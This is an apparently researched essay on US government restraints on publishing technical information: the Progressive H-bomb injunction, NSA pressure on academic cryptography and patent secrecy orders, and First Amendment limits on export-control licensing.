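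Most of the evidence came in affidavits, and the defence later complained that Warren had refused to hear live testimony. Theodore Postol, an Argonne physicist who had never worked on weapons, swore that a competent physicist who saw Teller's encyclopedia diagram would reach Morland's ideas "not within years, but within hours". Seven other physicists supported him. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, said an affidavit by Jack Rosengren, one of the government's main technical witnesses, was misleading and partly wrong.

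The government had the support of the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the heads of both weapons laboratories, and Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs. Bethe wrote that the article contained technical errors but correctly described the essential design, which he had not found in the public literature. He believed the article would substantially hasten other countries' work on hydrogen bombs.

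Some of the defence's evidence helped the government. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at MIT, swore that the article was not nearly enough to let another nation build a hydrogen bomb, but he also swore that it could shorten the time a nation needed to build one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the court to appoint independent experts. Warren declined because he thought they would only add to the opinions on both sides.

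### Warren's ruling

On 26 March Warren said he was ready to grant a preliminary injunction, which would stop publication until a full trial. He first gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to consider mediation by two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media, and a lawyer or retired judge. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, his ruling followed a failed last-minute plea for voluntary censorship. In his formal findings, dated 28 March, Warren wrote that the injunction was entered that day, though he later dated it to 26 March.

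On the statute, Warren accepted that parts of the article were Restricted Data and held that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes publishing in a magazine. He also found that the defendants had "reason to believe" that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, although Knoll and Day had sworn that they had no such belief. The government had argued in its complaint that officials gave the defendants that reason when they warned the magazine. If a warning is enough, an agency can satisfy this requirement itself by warning an author. Warren did not discuss the born-classified theory by name, but he applied the Act to a private journalist's own synthesis, which was the result the government wanted from the theory.

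Warren thought the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a country would need a large, sophisticated industry and imaginative scientists to build the weapon. But he thought it could let a medium-sized nation move faster by showing it which approaches to avoid. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, an oversight that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test, so he inferred that the information could not be as easy to obtain as the defence claimed.

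Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case from this one in three ways. The Pentagon Papers were historical, covering events three to twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing them would affect national security, beyond possible embarrassment. And no statute had authorised an injunction against them, whereas section 2280 of the Atomic Energy Act authorised one here, which he considered the most important difference. His second point is doubtful, because Justices Stewart and White thought some of those documents should stay secret.

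Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute, because the government had met Stewart's test. This is the weakest part of the ruling. He found that the article "could" help a nation move faster and shorten its programme, but then that publication "will" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by doing so. In his conclusions of law he wrote of the "likelihood" of such injury. Stewart had written "surely", as the *New York Times* and other newspapers pointed out in a brief on appeal. It is also hard to see how the damage could be immediate, since the existing thermonuclear powers had taken two to nine years to get from their first fission explosion to a hydrogen bomb, according to an affidavit for the government printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979).

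Warren seems to have decided the matter by comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, but not if they are dead. He called this difference in consequences the "disparity of risk" and compared the technical passages to the wartime troop movements mentioned in *Near*.

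Warren's comparison has obvious force, but he never estimated how likely either mistake was to cause the harm he feared. His order was certain to injure free speech, while annihilation required another country to read the article, build the bomb sooner because of it, and use it. If a judge may ignore those probabilities, the government will win whenever the feared harm is severe enough.

Warren also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The editors and Morland objected on appeal that the First Amendment does not let a court decide what the press needs to print.

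### Public documents and the ruling of June

In May a researcher for the ACLU, Dimitri Rotow, found a report on the 1956 weapons tests on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake, along with a similar report on the 1958 tests, and both had been available there for several years. By May the government's case rested on three concepts in the design: separate stages, compression and "radiation coupling", the means by which one stage sets off the next. The government conceded that the report on the 1958 tests revealed all three. The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction.

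On 15 June, Warren refused to lift the injunction. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) held that declassifying a secret by mistake does not put it in the public domain. He relied on an earlier ruling that classified information stays outside the public domain until there has been "official disclosure of it". That ruling concerned a book by a former CIA officer who had promised to keep secrets, whereas Morland had made no such promise. Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had read the reports. He counted this doubt against the magazine, saying that it had not shown the injunction to be ineffective, even though the government bears the burden of justifying a prior restraint.

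The defence also presented articles from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine. Warren accepted that a *Sentinel* article touched on radiation coupling, but found it too speculative to count as a disclosure. He thought Morland's article differed because it described all three concepts together in detail.

### Secrecy inside the litigation

The government could not explain why the article was dangerous without saying which parts were right. It admitted in a sealed memorandum that its lawsuit had confirmed the article was "essentially correct". Its experts' affidavits identified Morland's errors and added design information, so they were more sensitive than the article. Warren took them *in camera* (out of public view), and the government opposed letting the defendants see them.

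Anyone who wanted to read these papers needed a security clearance. By Morland's count, the government issued 45 special clearances to defence lawyers, their staff and expert witnesses, and 23 more to court personnel, including four judges. The three individual defendants refused clearances, which they thought would amount to permanent gag orders. They agreed not to ask their own lawyers too closely about the secret part of the case. Morland did not learn until September which three concepts the case centred on. He was embarrassed to read a sealed brief in which his lawyers had argued that he could not have revealed radiation coupling because he had described it incorrectly.

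The defence's experts had similar trouble. Five of the physicists who supported Postol could not legally read the article they were giving evidence about, because the Justice Department had refused to clear three of them before the injunction hearing and the other two had refused clearance on principle. Officials divided Postol's testimony into a public and a secret affidavit. They deleted the page numbers of his references to published works, including two college textbooks, from the released version of the secret affidavit but left them in the public one, so a reader who compared the two could see which pages mattered.

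Some claims were also hard to challenge because they were secret. In a sealed affidavit, Rosengren and his colleague William Grayson alleged that Morland must have had extensive guidance from someone with access to secret design information. DeVolpi and colleagues believed that this charge impressed the court, and that the defence could not discuss it openly because the government would not declassify any of it. While working on their book, they reviewed the government's analysis of the article and found no basis for the charge. They were not neutral, since officials had suspected scientists at their own laboratory of leaking, but the government never prosecuted anyone.

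The reasons for the June ruling were secret at first. Warren issued a one-page public order and explained it in a sealed appendix, and MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* notes that the court did not allow the defendants to read his opinion. The Department of Energy also classified the letter to Senator Glenn in which the Argonne physicists had complained that the government's affidavits confirmed Morland's guesses.

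### The appeal and the government's withdrawal

The defendants asked the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court for a faster hearing, and both refused. In its August brief, the government added the argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical data because they are not an "essential part of any exposition of ideas". The defence replied that this argument had no precedent and that people need technical facts to debate scientific and political questions. Three appeal judges heard the case in Chicago in mid-September.

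Before the judges could rule, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, made the question moot. He had run a contest for hydrogen-bomb designs based on public information, to be won by the first design that the Department of Energy classified. He described his own design in a long letter to Senator Charles Percy, partly to show how much an amateur could deduce. The Department classified the letter and obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, the student newspaper in Berkeley. The *Chicago Tribune* told the government it meant to print parts of the letter anyway. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper run by striking reporters, published the letter.

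The government dropped its case the next day, 192 days after the restraining order. DeVolpi and colleagues called it the longest prior restraint on publication in American history. The magazine printed Morland's article unaltered in its November issue. A month later it published a page of his corrections, some of which he had taken from court papers released after the case ended. The litigation therefore led to a more accurate description of the bomb than the article the government had sued to stop.

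### What precedent remains

The magazine still wanted a judgment. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* (1979) reported that the Justice Department had asked for the case to be declared moot and for some of the documents to stay secret permanently, and that the editors were resisting. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October without an opinion (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), so the magazine did not get its ruling. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

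The only precedent is therefore one district judge's preliminary injunction. Warren decided on affidavits, before any trial, that the government was likely to win, and no higher court reviewed his reading of the Act or the First Amendment. Such a ruling does not bind other judges, though a lawyer may cite it and a judge may find it persuasive. MTSU's statement that the opinion continues to provide precedent for later decisions about classification is correct only in this sense. MTSU also reports that the appeals court vacated the injunction.

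DeVolpi and colleagues observed that by withdrawing from the case, the government kept its born-secret reading of the Act intact, since no court had rejected it. Anthony Lewis of the *New York Times* thought the six months of restraint were themselves "a dangerous precedent", which other administrations and courts could use.

### Was the ruling right, and did publication do harm?

Newspapers were cautious at first. On 11 March the *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint a "tolerable price" for a monthly magazine. By 25 March it had concluded that the government had failed to prove a sure, grave and immediate harm. After the injunction, it wrote that Warren had deferred to official witnesses whose policy judgments he felt too ignorant to dispute. The American Society of Newspaper Editors joined the appeal in May.

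Even some supporters of press freedom wished the magazine had given way. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists said it had an obligation to other publications not to provoke "unnecessary and possibly unwinnable fights". Goodale, who rejected the government's theory, also thought it might be wiser not to push this case to a final decision, because the facts were unsympathetic and the courts were conservative.

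Warren's best argument was that Congress had authorised injunctions in this field and that the statute's word "communicates" can naturally include printing something in a magazine. His case for harm looks weaker in hindsight, because it depended on his finding that nobody had published the idea of radiation coupling. In private letters to Bethe, Kidder argued that any foreign team would gather the published articles and inevitably deduce the secret from them. Bethe agreed that they differed over whether to consider the articles separately or together. According to Morland, Kidder believed that he eventually persuaded Bethe that the idea had effectively been public by the mid-1970s.

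The predicted spread of hydrogen bombs did not happen. Morland pointed out that twenty-four years later the world still had the same five acknowledged thermonuclear powers. He also reported that the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had initially told him that millions of people would suffer, changed his mind in a 1984 book. Dyson had come to think that the article took the mystery out of weapons design, and with it the scientific glory that drew first-rate scientists into the arms race.

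Morland's count is less conclusive than it sounds. India said it tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, although outside experts have disputed this, and North Korea announced a hydrogen-bomb test in 2017. No public evidence connects either programme to the article. But Warren had found that publication would speed up such programmes, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect a small saving of time inside a secret weapons project. By November 1979 a foreign designer could also have used Hansen's letter, perhaps the Los Alamos reports, and the government's confirmation that Morland was essentially right, so nobody can separate the article's effect from theirs.

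## The NSA and academic cryptography, 1975 to 1989

Unlike nuclear weapons design, cryptography has never been born classified in the United States. Congress passed no law giving it that status, and in 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography had it. From 1981 the NSA read academic papers before publication, but authors decided whether to submit them and whether to take the agency's advice. The agency settled for this arrangement after it failed to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act.

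The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. For decades, few people outside government did serious work on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which introduced public-key encryption. With an older cipher, the sender and recipient share one secret key, which they must first exchange safely. In a public-key system, each person has two related keys and publishes one. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the other key can read it, so strangers can communicate securely.

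The NSA "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", according to an internal agency history declassified in 2009 and quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without any secret material. Its view had no legal effect because neither the executive order on classification nor any statute covered such private work. The agency could still try to use export rules, research grants and patent law.

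### The 1977 letter about export law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute about its cryptography papers, which included Hellman's. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which required a licence to export weapons, cryptographic devices or technical data about either. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

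Hellman had earlier asked the agency which subjects he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that he could legally publish. The lawyer added informally that the university would defend him, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. The lawyer recommended that Hellman speak for them, partly because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying the legal bills of people it did not employ. The students still wanted to present, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

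The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative, so it is poor evidence of NSA policy. It does show that a vague rule can change behavior without being enforced, since Meyer's private reading of the regulations changed who spoke at an academic conference. Justice Department lawyers thought the regulations were unconstitutional as a restraint on cryptographic ideas.

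### Pressure over research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, paid for much of the basic research in cryptography. In June 1975 one of its grantees, who also worked with the NSA, told the NSF official Fred Weingarten that only the NSA could legally fund such research. Weingarten held up new cryptography grants while he checked. Six days later the NSF's lawyers replied that they could find no such law, and that the NSA's lawyers knew of none.

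In April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten said he had already looked into this, and they dropped the point, only remarking offhand that they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to send them grant proposals for technical review, but said he would not accept a recommendation to reject one for secret reasons. Three weeks later Corry wrote to thank the Foundation for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of its grants. John Pasta, who ran the division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this.

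The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the Foundation to refuse grants. The internal history gives some reason to doubt that the agency's interest was purely technical. Ronald Rivest of MIT had developed the RSA public-key system with Leonard Adleman and Adi Shamir, using a Foundation grant that the NSA had reviewed. According to the history, the wording of his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

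In July and August 1980 the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the Foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), an account for the National Academies, reports that the agency had concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The NSA suggested that both men contact it directly about funding. On 14 August the Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his project, explaining only that this was an "interagency matter". Inman telephoned the next day to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work.

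Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". Inman told *Science* that the proposals had simply looked like good ones to start the NSA's own grants programme. In the magazine's report of his explanation, he did not mention the warning about publication.

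The Foundation gave Adleman his grant that December on the condition that he report any results that might need classifying, let the Foundation review them before he published, and wait up to sixty days for an answer. MIT objected that these terms conflicted with its policy and were unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The Foundation negotiated different wording and funded Rivest in September 1981. The dispute did not stop either man's research, but Adleman's grant required him to wait before publishing, which voluntary review had never done. He accepted that duty by taking the money, much as companies in the 1960s had accepted secrecy by signing contracts with the Atomic Energy Commission.

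### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The NSA's only direct power over a private person's idea came from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The policy began in 1917 as a wartime measure, and Congress made it permanent during the Korean War without explaining why the government needed it in peacetime.

When an inventor files a patent application, Patent Office examiners with security clearances compare it with lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. If the government has no property interest in the invention and the Commissioner of Patents thinks that disclosing it "might" harm national security, the Commissioner shows the application to those agencies. If the head of one of them concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. If an agency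 has a property interest, perhaps because it paid for the work, it can request an order itself and need only believe that disclosure might do harm.

An order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times. An inventor who wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, and may also lose the patent. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the defence agencies and issued 243 orders. Of these, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings, most of them presumably from the government and its contractors.

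Inventors had little chance of overturning an order. They had to petition for its withdrawal and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the government withdrew the order before the Secretary decided. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. The Act entitles inventors to compensation, but they have to prove the market value of an invention they are not allowed to show to customers. The Defense Department reported 29 compensation claims to the committee since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested.

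A secrecy order differs from a born-classified rule because an official must decide on each application, and because the Act does not cover inventors who never seek a patent. But an order can bind a person who has had no other dealings with the government. The test for imposing one is also looser than the test for classifying a document, since the agency need not identify or describe the damage it expects. President Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation kept existing orders in force without review until March 1979. In 1980 the NSA still had seven orders in force, six of them on code machines and similar inventions from the 1930s.

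### The orders against Davida and Nicolai

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed a cipher device to keep intruders out of computers, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 he received a secrecy order, which the NSA had requested. The order gave no reason or end date and included no instructions for appealing.

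Davida could not see how to obey the order. He first heard about it by telephone, while several students waited within earshot. He had described some of the work in a grant proposal, and his department might have sent a technical report on it to anyone who asked. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which meant involving colleagues, and he worried about having to prove that he was not the source of any leak.

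The university protested, newspapers across the country covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June. Inman later said that a mid-level official had made the decision and that the material had already appeared in print. He also thought the complaints about academic freedom were unfair, arguing that someone who seeks a patent means to share an invention only for profit. He said the agency would not have sought an order if Davida had published in a journal. The agency was therefore using its strongest power on inventors who sought patents, even though an academic could publish the same idea freely.

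At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and two other inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Inman had approved this order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he told *Science* that when uncertain, "we should err on the side of national security". Today's executive order on classification, by contrast, tells officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the government lifted the secrecy order in October 1978. The inventors received their patent in February 1980.

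In both cases the inventors prevailed through publicity, without a ruling from a court or the Secretary of Commerce. Inman then required a board of senior employees to agree before the NSA requested any order. He also told the House Committee on Government Operations that the agency had dropped 62 orders in one recent year. The committee welcomed this but would not excuse Davida's order as a well-meant mistake by a subordinate, because the Act makes the head of the agency responsible.

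### Secrecy orders today

More secrecy orders are in force now than in 1980, when there were about 3,500. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's figures for recent years. The last column is the number of orders on private inventors, whom officials call "John Does".

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
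|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders over those five years, or about one in nine. The figures do not show how many of the 6,471 orders in force apply to private inventors. Their share of new orders varies widely from year to year, and was 43 of 85 in fiscal 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) put the total in force for fiscal 2025 at 6,543 and the new private orders at 18. The NSA requested only two of the 674, both in 2024, so cryptography now accounts for very little of the system unless other agencies are requesting orders on it.

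In 1980 the House committee asked Congress to justify the Act in peacetime, to require more demonstrable harm and to consider letting the Commissioner refuse an agency's request. Agencies still renew orders year after year, and inventors face the same fine and prison term. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought orders on private inventors might be especially open to challenge as prior restraints, but knew of nobody who had challenged one on those grounds.

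### Admiral Inman's case for controls

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and he made his case at more length in a speech the following January. He feared that academics would rediscover the methods his agency used to break foreign codes, and that foreign governments would read the results and improve their systems. Researchers might also publish principles on which American code machines relied. Wallerstein noted that some of the machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. A theoretical advance could therefore weaken equipment that would stay in service for years.

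*Science* reported that Inman wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed safeguards that the Atomic Energy Act lacked. The restrictions would cover only a central core of information likely to do discernible harm. The government would carry the burden of proof and need approval from a court, perhaps a special one. Anyone who lost money would receive full and prompt compensation. He also said that halting private research altogether would be "a disservice to everyone".

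Davida doubted that anyone could draw a line around such a core. He told the House committee that theory and application are often nearly the same in computer science, because a programmer with a microprocessor can turn an abstract procedure into a working machine overnight. Hellman argued that the intelligence at stake was small and shrinking. He thought that only developing countries still lacked secure equipment and would soon get it, and he cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could read only 4 per cent of the traffic it intercepted. As the most computerised country, the United States also had the most to lose from weak civilian encryption. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, agreed that policy had given too little weight to civilian needs. They warned that controls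 could also discourage researchers from related subjects. But their study was unclassified, so they could not weigh these concerns against the intelligence losses.

Inman told the House committee that publication had caused the country to lose vital information in documented cases, but that he could not describe them in an open hearing. The committee responded in its report with a story from the Pentagon Papers litigation. The government had given a judge, under seal, a decoded North Vietnamese naval order as its worst example of the harm that publication would do. An earlier NSA director had sent the order over by courier. A *Washington Post* reporter found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings. The episode suggests that officials can sincerely misjudge what is still secret, though it doesn't show that Inman was wrong.

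According to the internal history, a panel inside the NSA gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary methods. Corrigan-Gibbs concluded from agency documents and Hellman's recollections that Inman first sought a law along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. The history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect individual rights or academic freedom.

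### The Public Cryptography Study Group

After Davida's secrecy order and Inman's call for a dialogue, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. The group first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists from the professional societies, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel Daniel Schwartz, and Davida. Werner Baum, who had been Davida's chancellor when the order arrived, chaired the group.

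Schwartz asked the group to assume that publication could sometimes endanger national security, because secrecy prevented him from proving it. The members had no clearances and had not asked for any. In May they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether they wanted one. An observer, the mathematician Cipher Deavours, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some were or had been paid consultants to the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations was also uneasy that the group had accepted the threat without proof and that nobody had given its public members the Justice Department's opinion on the export rules.

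According to Wallerstein, the group first considered requiring authors to submit all cryptography papers to the NSA, an approach the agency favoured. The group rejected this partly because it could not assess the need for secrecy, and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily if they had a choice. A draft from September 1980 was still only "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Under that draft, a committee would have advised the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop a disputed paper. The final version recommended a trial in which neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) brought this version to computer scientists in a professional journal.

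Davida alone dissented. He doubted that the NSA could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, though no compulsory system followed. Finally, he thought the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that the government needed controls. This last objection was reasonable, because the group had endorsed a review system without seeing proof of the danger.

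### How the review worked

After consulting the technical societies, the NSA would choose which subjects to cover and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. It would return each manuscript promptly, request any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author could also ignore the agency and publish.

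By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA. It objected to two and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field then produced fewer than a hundred papers a year, so a large part of it was evidently cooperating. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received, but she did not say how many that was (Markoff 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). These figures suggest that the agency used its influence sparingly. They do not show whether its objections were sound, and they leave out authors who submitted nothing because they expected trouble.

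The NSA was not fully satisfied either, because journals and their reviewers received papers at the same time as the agency, and a "blockbuster" result could spread before the agency had read it. The agency expected this risk to grow as companies entered the field. The House Committee on Government Operations also warned that the agency might exhaust authors' goodwill by not explaining its requests. It summed up the agency's usual message to them as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why".

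### Merkle's paper of 1989

In 1989, Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had let Hellman speak for them in 1977, wrote "A Software Encryption Function" while working at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) suited special-purpose hardware and ran slowly as software. Merkle described two ciphers that ran fast on ordinary computers, so people could protect their data without buying extra equipment. He also wrote that DES keys were too short and that the standard's designers should have published the criteria for its internal tables.

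Xerox showed the paper to the government while applying for a licence to export a program. The company said the NSA then asked it not to publish, although the agency said it had no record of a review. Xerox held the paper back. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, already had a copy from one of the colleagues Merkle had asked for comments. On 13 July he posted the text on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and it reached more than 8,000 sites.

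Gilmore wrote in his announcement, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from another part of Xerox. A Xerox vice-president told Markoff that NSA pressure had nothing to do with the company's decision. Gilmore sold nothing to the agency, so it had no such influence over him. He also offered printed copies of the paper for ten dollars each and argued that this made it a publication, which the export rules exempted. He faced no criminal charge and Xerox did not sue, though Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

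Under a voluntary system, the NSA could only use persuasion, and it had persuaded the author's employer, Xerox. Gilmore wrote that Xerox had been handing out the paper without conditions for months before the agency heard of it, and anyone with one of those copies could have published it.

### Why the system lasted and why it faded

Wallerstein listed three unusual features of cryptography around 1980: only a few dozen people worked in it, and most of them knew one another; the agency reviewing their papers understood the subject as well as they did; and papers that might interfere with the agency's work were rare. He thought these conditions did not hold elsewhere in science. They hold only in part for frontier AI, where a handful of companies build the models but many people study them.

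Authors also lost little by cooperating, since they only had to mail an extra copy to the NSA and usually got it back without objections. The agency had no power to forbid publication, so there was no order to challenge in court, and the constitutional question stayed open. Some researchers also thought the government's concerns were real. Others refused to take part. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Landau wrote that her field had been free from restraint "until now".

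The system ran for about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. Banks, software companies and ordinary computer owners came to need encryption, which drew people into the field who had commercial reasons to publish and no ties to the NSA. Computer networks also let anyone with a copy of a paper send it around the world in a day.

By then the agency had turned to methods that did not depend on authors' consent. According to the internal history, Inman got the Office of Naval Research, which also funded universities, to agree to coordinate its grants with the NSA. The agency also influenced technical standards. When IBM was designing the DES in the 1970s, the NSA pressed for keys of 48 bits instead of 64, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so an exhaustive search became 256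 times easier than it would have been with 64-bit keys. In his 1979 speech, Inman called the charge that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs judged that denial misleading at best, and academics had good reason to want more than the agency's word about the harm their papers might do.

Inman later said that the damage was smaller than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new methods, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had projected. He had also come to worry about the theft of secrets from poorly protected American companies, and said that if he faced the choice again he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Hellman still believed he had been right about the need for public cryptography, but regretted following his ego in the heat of the dispute instead of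 trying to work out what was right.

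## Export licences for code and technical data

The NSA's review of academic papers was voluntary, but export law could require researchers to get a licence before they published. Two sets of regulations control exports of information as well as goods. The State Department's ITAR, the arms regulations that Joseph Meyer cited in his 1977 letter, cover weapons and military technology. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover civilian products and technology that could also have military uses. Wilfully exporting without a required licence is a crime under both.

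### When a lecture counts as an export

Under the EAR, disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the definition at the time covered conversations and visual inspections. For encryption software, it also covered posting code on the internet, unless the person posting it took precautions to keep it from going abroad.

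A professor who explained a controlled technique to a class with one foreign student could therefore need a licence. So could someone who posted a paper on the open internet, where foreigners could read it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that the government used the rules on technical data to restrict the presentation of research at open scientific meetings within the United States, because foreigners might learn of it.

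Export control is milder than a born-classified rule in that Americans may still discuss controlled information with one another. But researchers must work out for themselves whether export regulations cover a new result, as they must under the Atomic Energy Act.

### The Justice Department's objection

On 11 May 1978 John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent President Carter's science adviser *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, an opinion on private research in cryptography. The office concluded that the ITAR licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it placed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas without meaningful safeguards.

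The office thought the government might be able to keep the scheme if it made two changes, which the office restated in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). The State Department would have to define more precisely when it would grant or refuse a licence, and accept the burden of getting a court to promptly review any decision to block a communication.

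By 1981 the State Department had drafted narrower rules, but they did not provide for court review. The office saw no constitutional problem with requiring a licence under these rules from a company that agrees to help a foreign firm make weapons. It relied on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), in which an American aerospace company had sent technical data to a French firm after the government refused it a licence. The appeals court ordered a retrial under a narrower reading of the rules, but agreed that the government could control such help because the information was part of a larger transaction.

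The office took a different view of people who only had reason to know that someone might take the information they shared abroad and use it to make arms, such as a university lecturer or an engineer talking with foreign friends at home. It called this "the difference between conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing". The office considered it presumptively unconstitutional to require such people to get a licence, except in special circumstances such as a grave and immediate threat to national security.

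A companion opinion dealt with proposed changes to the EAR. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, the office thought the government could reach far more conduct by punishing people afterwards than by licensing them in advance.

The State Department tried again in 1984, with an exemption that let a university or company share unclassified data with its own full-time foreign employees. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) noted that this did not cover students, part-time staff, conference visitors or friends. The office also could not conceive of circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain. These opinions were advice within the executive branch and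 did not bind any court. Encryption stayed under licence for another sixteen years.

### The safeguards in Freedman v. Maryland

In a film censorship case, the Supreme Court had already set out what a licensing scheme for speech needs. Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film to a state board before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state conceded that the film would have received a licence but convicted him anyway.

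In the Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices reversed the conviction. They did not forbid all advance review of films, but held that it needs these safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court to stop the showing.
- Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
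- The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

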